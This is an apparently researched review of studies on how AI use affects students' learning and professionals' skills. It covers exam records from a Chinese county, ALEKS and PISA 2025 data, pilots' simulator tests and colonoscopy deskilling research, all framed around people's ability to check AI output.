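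Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session, participants judged some items, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct verdict, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

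The decline appeared only in judgements participants made just after using the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had any help, did not change significantly. The study also had no group that practised without AI, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. Boredom or harder items, rather than harm from the chatbot, could therefore explain the decline.

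Surveys of existing habits give mixed results. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often judged fewer of the four solutions correctly. But 16 of the 22 wrong judgements were rejections of correct solutions, so the correlation does not show that heavy users were too trusting. The correlation could also arise because weaker students use AI more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who were more familiar with chatbots, or trusted them more, were less accurate when a chatbot's answer was wrong. Trust helped when the answer was right, which would be expected if trust made people readier to accept any answer without changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference among Dissanayake's programmers.

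Trattner proposes an experiment that would give a clearer answer. Researchers would randomly assign people to check claims with an AI that gives its verdict first, with an AI that shows the evidence and asks for their judgement first, or without AI. A fourth group would do an unrelated task. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. If the AI groups did worse than the group that had practised without AI, they would have missed some useful practice. If they also did worse than the group that had not practised, using AI would probably have weakened their ability to judge claims. A version for schools would need to last much longer and use schoolwork that includes both errors and correct answers that pupils could wrongly reject.

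### When errors become rare

As AI improves, students see fewer errors they can practise spotting. In the Turkish maths experiment, GPT-4 answered about half of the problems correctly, so a student who checked 20 of its answers a week would have seen about ten errors. With a system that is wrong once in 200 answers, she would see about one error every ten weeks.

People also get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for it longer, according to research on human monitoring cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Dissanayake and colleagues saw a possible hint of this over a much shorter time. Programmers fixed half of the hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a task with correct code came in between. With so few cases, the true difference could be much smaller.

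When errors are rare, a reviewer's objections are also less likely to be right. The reviewer from the earlier example catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct readings. About a quarter of her objections are justified if the tool gets 20 scans in 1,000 wrong, but only about 3% are if it gets 2 in 1,000 wrong. She would then have good reason to object less often, and would miss more of the remaining errors as a result.

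Her employer would also find it harder to notice a decline. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that a test with few errors often produces hit rates of 0% or 100%, which make d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors. On a test with two errors, catching both then gives a hit rate of 83% and catching one gives 50%, so a single lucky guess can change d′ by almost 1, more than the loss of skill in the earlier example.

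Even 20 errors are too few to measure a reviewer's hit rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 16 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If the tool errs twice in every 1,000 scans, she would have to read about 10,000 scans to see 20 errors, and the hospital might replace the tool before then.

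## School records and surveys since chatbots arrived

Children do homework for ten years or more, but most chatbot experiments covered a few hours of it at most. School records cover much longer periods and reflect what students do when they choose their own tools. But nobody assigned these students to use AI or go without it, so researchers have to work out whether AI changed their results or whether the students who used it were already different.

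### How many students use AI

The broadest figures on student AI use come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds every few years. The 2025 round asked how often students used chatbots to summarise a text, research a new topic, draft an assignment or, more generally, "to help me learn". According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, only 14% of students in OECD countries said they never or almost never used one for any of these purposes, and about one in five said they used one almost every day.

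Students may not report their AI use accurately. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course, a fifth of whom relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Surveys of younger students have found that they admit to cheating about as often as before ChatGPT. If their answers are accurate, chatbots may mostly have replaced older ways of copying, but students may also be hiding their AI use or not counting it as cheating.

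### Exam results in a Chinese county

The most detailed records come from a county in central China with more than a million people. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary students, using 30 months of data collected between September 2022 and June 2025. The local education bureau supplied results from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. For 18,345 of the students, the bureau also had marks from a digital homework platform, which recorded how long each assignment took.

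In June 2025, the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. That is close to the 84% of American upper-secondary students who reported using generative AI for schoolwork in a 2025 College Board study.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much users' and non-users' scores changed. Comparing only their scores in June 2025 would not isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups might always have differed. Suppose a student scores 100 in December, starts using AI in January and scores 82 in June, while students who never take up AI go from 100 to 102 over the same months. Her score fell by 18 and theirs rose by 2, so the method puts the effect of AI at −20. This removes any fixed difference between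 the groups, such as ability, and anything that affects both equally, such as a hard exam. It assumes that, without AI, users' scores would have changed by the same amount as non-users' scores.

Before students started using AI, their scores tracked those of students who never did almost exactly. Six to ten months after they started, their homework scores were 18% higher than the method predicts they would have been without AI, and their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. An average assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. The exam loss was small in the first month and grew for about half a year before levelling off.

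Strömberg and colleagues also examined two entrance exams, the Zhongkao for senior high school and the Gaokao for college. On average, AI users scored only about 5% to 7% lower, but many had started recently. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao. The gap probably takes time to appear because the exams cover several years of material, and a student who took up AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

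These exams decide which school or college a student can enter, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the results. It was a more plausible explanation for the paid adults in the fractions experiments. But the entrance-exam estimates are weaker than the monthly ones in other ways. Students take each exam only once, so the researchers could not check whether the scores of users and non-users had followed the same trend before the users started using chatbots. The two-year figures also depend on the few students who had started by mid-2023.

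### Who lost the most

Most of the loss was among students who appeared to be outsourcing their homework to AI. The researchers could not see what students typed into the chatbots, so they inferred outsourcing from how long students spent on each assignment. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes, and the researchers classified AI users who took less than that as outsourcing. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users fell into this group. Students in the group had very high homework marks and very low exam marks.

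AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. They also got better homework marks, so they were probably using AI for homework too. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, which suggests they were not simply stronger students. But they may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues therefore warn that making other students spend longer on homework would not necessarily restore their learning.

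Students saved between two and three hours a week on homework, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, which seems too little to explain the exam results by itself. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice, as research on the testing effect implies, and that students who outsource their weekend assignments probably do the same with other schoolwork. Students who have not practised last week's material may also learn less from this week's lessons.

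The loss in monthly exams varied a good deal between groups:

| Students or subjects | Change in monthly exam scores after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Use AI for up to 1 hour a week | −5% |
| Use AI for 5 hours a week or more | −30% |
| Lower secondary (grades 7–9) | −24% |
| Upper secondary (grades 10–12) | −17% |
| Lowest third in earlier exams | −16% |
| Highest third in earlier exams | −24% |
| Social sciences, average | −27% |
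| Sciences and maths, average | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |

The larger loss among strong students is worrying because some oversight jobs need rare skill. Ellington's review of calculator studies also found, tentatively, that high-ability students lost some skill in unaided computation. The evidence here is stronger, but in a simpler comparison that included recent adopters, strong students lost no more than others on the Gaokao.

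The harm may be shrinking. Students who had been using AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 and about 16% lower in June 2025. The loss also shrank among a fixed group who had all started in October 2022, which suggests that differences between earlier and later adopters don't fully explain the change. Students or teachers may have adapted, perhaps by learning which uses of AI hurt exam results. A loss of 16% is still large, and the records don't show whether it will keep falling.

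Schools had little reason to react early. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% over the first two school years. By June 2025, when most students were using it, the estimated drop was 9.9%. Each teacher also saw marks in only one subject, where a student's score can fall sharply for many reasons.

### Other explanations for the fall

The starting dates are a weak point because students had to remember when they first used AI, sometimes more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but nobody checked whether they did. Exam scores did not begin to fall before the reported dates, as they would have if students had reported starting later than they did. If students had reported starting too early, perhaps because they registered and then ignored the app, the loss would seem to build up more slowly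 than it did, but its full size would not change.

A student might also have guessed when she started using AI from her marks. If she remembered them starting to slide in March, she might assume she took up AI then. The researchers' checks would not catch this mistake. But the slide itself would still need an explanation, because marks hardly ever fell this much among students who didn't use AI.

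The same fact helps address self-selection. A student who becomes ill or loses interest in school might turn to AI and stop studying at the same time, and the method would then wrongly attribute the resulting decline to AI. Strömberg and colleagues looked for similar declines among students who were not using AI, including in 2022 and 2023, when nearly all students were in that group, and found only a handful. Students also became ill or lost interest in those years, so these causes cannot explain most of the loss, though they may have added to it.

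Teachers write the monthly exams and might have made them easier as more students fell behind. This does not seem to have distorted the result, because the loss was about 23% on exams that were the same across the county. The researchers also found no sign that non-users did worse when more of their classmates used AI.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A 20% fall in the monthly average is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. In the Turkish maths experiment, students who had practised with a chatbot that gave them answers lost only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

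Part of the gap comes from averaging marks across subjects. A student who is weak in maths may be good at English, so students' averages across seven to nine subjects differ less than their marks in any one subject. The same fall in marks is therefore larger in standard deviations when measured on averages. In maths alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would take an average student to about the 20th percentile.

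The Chinese maths loss was about four times as large as the Turkish one in standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the two results are similar in percentage terms (22% against 17%), but that comparison understates the difference. Six months of copying homework could well do more damage than a few practice sessions. But effects this large are rare in education research, and the exact figures need confirmation outside this one county, though the direction of the effect is much more secure.

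### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. They did not observe AI use directly, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem has no text to paste, because the student has to read a plot and move things on the screen. If students were using AI to skip work, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems after ChatGPT came out.

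The records covered 3.2 million attempts at problems from 2015 to 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31.3% in high school, 26.9% in college and 9.0% in middle school. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems, so the fall reversed the earlier trend. The platform added no AI tutor or AI-written hints in these years.

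Students who finish faster may still learn as much, for instance if a chatbot explains a step that would have held them up. The researchers looked for evidence of this in a related placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take it at home and others under supervision at a test centre. Response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems at home but did not change under supervision, which suggests that students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

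The researchers measured accuracy on a small set of questions that the platform assigns at random, so that its usual method of choosing questions would not distort the comparison. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% at home. If students had previously got 60% of the word problems right, those changes would take them to about 53% under supervision and 74% at home. A college that relied on unsupervised tests would have concluded that its new students were improving.

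The fall under supervision is the most important result for unaided skill, but also the least certain. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers argue that only AI could plausibly make accuracy fall under supervision and rise at home. AI is the obvious explanation for the rise at home, but the fall could have a separate cause. Word problems usually take more reading than graph problems, and teenagers' reading has been getting worse in many countries. The researchers found no comparable decline before ChatGPT, but their accuracy data begin only in 2020, so they could easily have missed a slow decline.

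The study also found the drop in study time in one group, students learning on the platform, but measured accuracy in another, students taking the placement test, so the researchers could not show that the students who rushed were the ones who later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The result could still be right, but it would be more convincing if outside researchers repeated it.

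### PISA 2025

PISA covers far more students than either of these studies, about 760,000 in 91 countries and economies. It tests each group of 15-year-olds only once, so researchers can use it to compare students who use AI with students who do not, but not to compare the same students before and after they started using AI.

Students who did not use AI for specific tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment, generally scored higher in science than those who did. Among users, those who used AI for summaries or research between once a month and twice a week scored higher than both lighter and heavier users. This advantage was smaller for drafting.

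The pattern was different for students who used AI "to help me learn". After the OECD adjusted for social background, weekly users scored about the same as non-users. Students who used it almost every day scored lower, and so did those who used it twice a month or less.

AI probably did not cause the low scores of occasional users. A student who consults a chatbot twice a month loses little practice, and weekly users, who could lose more, did better. More likely, some students turn to AI only when they are stuck, and students who often get stuck have lower scores to begin with. The same could be true of some daily users. The OECD warns that the lower scores of AI users may reflect who uses AI and how, and do not necessarily mean that AI harmed these students.

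Some accounts of the results ignored this warning. The Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) has the browser title "AI is hurting student test scores", although its headline is more careful. *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (Education International, 2026), published by a federation of teachers' unions, lists excessive use of AI as a contributing factor in the decline, alongside shorter attention spans and too few teachers. AI may well have contributed, but PISA cannot establish that it did.

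About six in ten students said that they had been asked in lessons to judge the quality of information produced by AI. Among these students, those who used AI to learn at least once a week did slightly better in science than non-users and occasional users. The lessons may not have made frequent use safer, though, since students from poorer families were less likely to get them, and once the OECD accounted for the social background of students and schools, there was no link on average between the lessons and science scores. PISA compared science scores, so the result doesn't show whether these students had become any better at judging AI output, which future overseers will need to do.

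### A decline that began before chatbots

According to the OECD, average reading scores in its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and maths scores fell by 22. Science scores fell gradually from 2009 to 2022 and then held steady. The declines began before ChatGPT appeared, so something else must have started them.

*PISA 2025*, a commentary by the OECD's education director (Schleicher, 2026), treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning. It reports particularly large falls on reading tasks that require students to evaluate information, reflect on it critically and combine several pieces of evidence. It also reports that "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, has become more common. An overseer needs these reading skills to assess an AI's report, so the trend matters for oversight even if AI had no part in it.

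Schleicher suggests that the likely causes are more reading on screens, less reading for pleasure and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic. He does not list AI. Effort may matter too, since PISA results do not affect students' grades and some students may not bother to read a long text twice. That lack of effort would still concern an employer who needs people to check routine output carefully.

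AI could still have made the decline worse. PISA reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, about half of the fall since 2015 in less than a third of the time. But reading fell most in PISA and science hardly changed, whereas AI users in China lost least in languages and considerably more in the sciences. The tests differ, so this does not rule out an effect of AI, but it does not support the idea that outsourcing homework caused most of the fall in reading.

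### What students say about their own thinking

Exam scores are a poor measure of whether students still have the habit of doubting. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about this habit. Between April and June 2025, the students rated how far they agreed with statements about their coursework, their trust in AI and how routinely they used it.

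Students who used AI more reported less reflection, which here means noticing gaps in one's own understanding. The link was strong. A student one standard deviation above average in AI use tended to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation below average in reflection, 0.41 below in critical thinking, and 0.21 below in the need to understand why something works. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Experience with AI did not protect students from this pattern, and those who were keen on technology and confident with computers were more prone to it.

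Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which routine AI use weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. They acknowledge that a single survey cannot show this. Students who never much liked puzzling over problems may be more likely to hand them to a chatbot. People are also poor judges of their own thinking, and a student who feels guilty about using AI may rate herself harshly.

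PISA results for younger students give a different impression. Students who used AI almost daily tended to report more curiosity than lighter users, and motivation to learn was generally highest among weekly users. The two surveys used different questions and covered different age groups, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that self-reports are not a reliable measure of how AI affects students' habits of thought.

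### Where the large sources agree

The Chinese records, ALEKS and PISA have different weaknesses, so a finding that appears in more than one of them deserves more confidence.

| | Chinese county | ALEKS | PISA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI use | Students recall when they started | None; inferred from the type of problem | Students report how often and why |
| Comparison | Users and non-users, before and after adoption | Word and graph problems, before and after ChatGPT | Users and non-users at one time |
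| Result without AI | Monthly exam scores 20% lower | Odds of a correct answer 25% lower | Science scores lower for daily users, similar for weekly users who use it to learn |
| Main weakness | One county and a surprisingly large effect | AI use not observed, uncertain accuracy result | Cannot separate cause from selection |

In China, students' work looked better on homework, where they could use AI, and got worse on exams, where they could not. In the ALEKS data, the same happened with tests taken at home and tests taken under supervision. The Turkish experiment found the same split when researchers assigned the chatbot at random. Errors in students' memories could distort the Chinese result but not the ALEKS one. A decline in reading could distort the ALEKS result, but it would not explain why Chinese students' maths scores fell after they took up AI.

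The Chinese records and PISA also both show some AI users doing as well as non-users. In China these were students who still spent the usual time on homework, and in PISA they were weekly users who said AI helped them learn. Neither source can show that other students would do as well if they copied these habits.

It is unclear at what age AI does the most harm. Younger students lost more in China, but on ALEKS they changed their behaviour least. Teachers in the Chinese county said that high school students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI, which may explain why they lost less. The ALEKS figures by age measure study time, not what students learned.

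*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that no existing evidence supports a claim of harm or benefit across the whole population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but do not know what users can do without the tool. Anthropic classified nearly half of 574,740 student conversations as direct requests in which the student engaged very little, but it had no test results for those students. Experiments measure unaided skill, but in about a thousand people at most. One of the longer experiments, by Barcaui, tested 120 undergraduates 45 days after they studied and found that those who had unrestricted access to ChatGPT while studying scored 11 percentage points lower than the others.

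Fan treats ALEKS as a partial exception because the platform has both scale and built-in tests. The Chinese records, which the review does not cover, narrow the gap further because they combine thousands of students with years of closed-book exams. They make it hard to argue that the harm appears only in short experiments. But they come from one county with its own exams and homework habits, so they can't be used to estimate the effect on students in France or Brazil, let alone on a generation. PISA comes closest to covering whole populations, but it is the least able to identify causes.

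Fan proposes closing the gap by recruiting thousands of students who agree to share their chatbot conversations, and linking those conversations to tests they later take without AI. The tests would cover the same topics and include unfamiliar problems. Researchers would then know what each student had asked the AI to do. Strömberg and colleagues had to guess this from homework times. If the tests included worked solutions, some of them wrong, they would also measure error detection, which none of the three large sources has done.

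## Studies of professionals who work with automation

Pilots and doctors who work with automation already do the kind of checking that some of today's pupils will do as adults. Researchers have measured how well these pilots and doctors perform with the automation switched off, in realistic simulators and on real patients. Most of them learned their jobs without automation, so the studies mainly test whether people lose a skill they once had (deskilling), and only a few studies follow trainees.

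Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make an industrial plant operator's job harder. Someone who used to control a process by hand now watches a machine do it and takes over when the machine fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and thinking skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can steady the process with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. But physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and automation removes the daily practice. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of those watching the early automated plants, who had once run them by hand.

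### Pilots with the automation switched off

Aviation researchers had already found that some flying skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

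Airline pilots fly often, but computers now do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly by hand early in their training. Only two still sometimes practised with all the automation off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that flight computers replaced.

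The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or its guidance display, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. Speed and altitude errors were somewhat more common than with the autopilot on, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Navigation was much worse. Only one of the 16 pilots got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. All but one could still operate the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what to do next, which the flight computer normally keeps track of for them.

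Casner and colleagues also switched off the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Most of these pilots were good at noticing a fault but had more trouble diagnosing it and deciding what to do. An overseer who suspects that an AI system is wrong also has to work out what the problem is and how to respond.

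The study doesn't prove that automation caused the errors. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without flight computers. Rare instrument failures may always have been hard to diagnose. The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This may mean that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, or that some pilots are more attentive than others.

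Finer measurements show that hand-flying skill fades too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, so they could have missed a considerable loss of precision in pilots who never strayed as far as 300 feet.

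Pilots may not notice their skills declining. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but they fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate on all five. The Turkish students who practised maths with a chatbot similarly misjudged their own learning.

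### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still has to find the growths the tool misses, which takes the same skill as working without it. The usual measure of that skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

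Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

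| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. They found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may mostly have missed less serious ones, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to confirm that.

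The trial randomised days with and without AI, but it did not randomise which doctors were exposed to AI at all. Budzyń and colleagues therefore had no comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI over the same months, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median age of 59 rather than 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. The second period also included a higher proportion of men, who have more adenomas than women. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, although the researchers only distinguished patients under 60 from older ones. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

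Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from those who came earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points, but doctors in this study found slightly fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months before. Something seems to have lowered detection whether or not AI was on. It could have been weaker searching by the doctors, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

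Chance may also have exaggerated the differences between centres. One centre's rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, and another's only from 21.7% to 20.9%. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three anyway. This could explain why some rates fell more than others, but not the average fall, since nobody picked these centres for their good results.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. It seems more likely that they searched less thoroughly because they had got used to the tool pointing things out. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over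 the screen when AI was on. Their study had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which might have helped to show whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. The detection rate can't show this, because nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors changed how they work but call this "skill reallocation" rather than deskilling. Doctors practise one part of the job less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or misleading. But the study measured only the part that got worse, so there is no evidence that the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they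 had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest later test found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is easier to record than how often they found adenomas, because it needs no laboratory test.

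| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. In the experienced group, three doctors' rates fell and three rose. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the tool, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of knowledge.

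The results may also differ for other reasons. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to miss. And the study was too small to rule out a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors, close to the 6-point fall in Poland.

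A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years while they worked both with and without AI. Their unaided detection did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring, but notes that developers of the AI tool were on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. (The editorial states that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake, since all 19 were very experienced.)

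Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these percentages came from only 31 and 16 cancers. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and the team thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some unmeasured way. That seems right, because a growth of that size is hard to overlook.

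Concern about deskilling is much more common than evidence of it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of American nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Another 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the research on colonoscopy inconsistent. One can reasonably conclude that AI can make experienced doctors search less carefully for a while, but not that it destroys their ability to search.

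### Trainees who learn with the tool

Trainees are a better guide to never-skilling, but there is far less evidence about them, and the one study that compares their later unaided work found that those trained with AI did better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six young Polish doctors, three trained with AI and three without, who had each completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. It covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did alone without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, a flat type that is hard to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

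The study included 6,000 patients but compared only three doctors with three others. Earlier research found that trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates typically vary by about 5 points around the average, chance alone would produce a gap this large between two groups of three about one time in five. The researchers also did not assign the doctors to training at random, so the AI group may have had better teachers or more talent.

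The result is still plausible. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. The AI-trained doctors seemed to take longer over each examination, though more than a third of the timings were missing. The tool worked like a second observer pointing at the screen, while trainees still had to steer the camera and a supervisor was there to correct them. This kind of training is more like using a guided AI tutor than a chatbot that completes a worksheet, because the chatbot leaves the pupil much less to do.

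The less experienced Norwegian doctors also showed no loss after using AI. But they were in the study for about two years, and beginners normally improve over that time. To find out whether AI slowed their learning, researchers would have needed to compare them with similar beginners who never used it. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase, too few to say much about them individually.

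Trials that test trainees only while they are using AI cannot show whether training with it weakens their unaided skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas while they were using it. The review identifies the effect of AI training on later unaided performance as the priority for future research.

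Beyond these studies, the case for never-skilling in medicine is mostly argument. In a letter printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to wait for the AI's markings and never learn to search systematically, as good endoscopists do. Like Budzyń and colleagues, they rely on the eye-movement experiment, but that experiment did not follow trainees to see how their skills developed.

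Others expect the problem to solve itself as tools improve. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports the view of Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the American hospital group MetroHealth. He once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can fix many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it illustrates how new tools can make an old skill unnecessary. The skill of checking a tool's work is harder to do without, because someone has to catch the tool's errors for as long as it makes them.

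There is even less evidence about junior programmers. Shen and Tamkin tested mostly experienced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues included a few beginners, who missed more faults than the others, but that would be expected even if AI had not affected their skills. To test for never-skilling, researchers would have to follow two groups of new programmers for several years, one with AI coding agents and one without, and then have both review faulty code. No one has done this yet, so the claim that a generation of programmers will never learn to review code is still an untested prediction.

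### From professionals to pupils

These professionals were all competent before researchers tested them, so the results are limited evidence about children. Casner and colleagues attribute their pilots' lasting hand-flying skills to thorough earlier practice, and warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back on basic training. Pupils who use AI from the start could miss that practice, so the finding that old skills survive neglect offers little reassurance about them.

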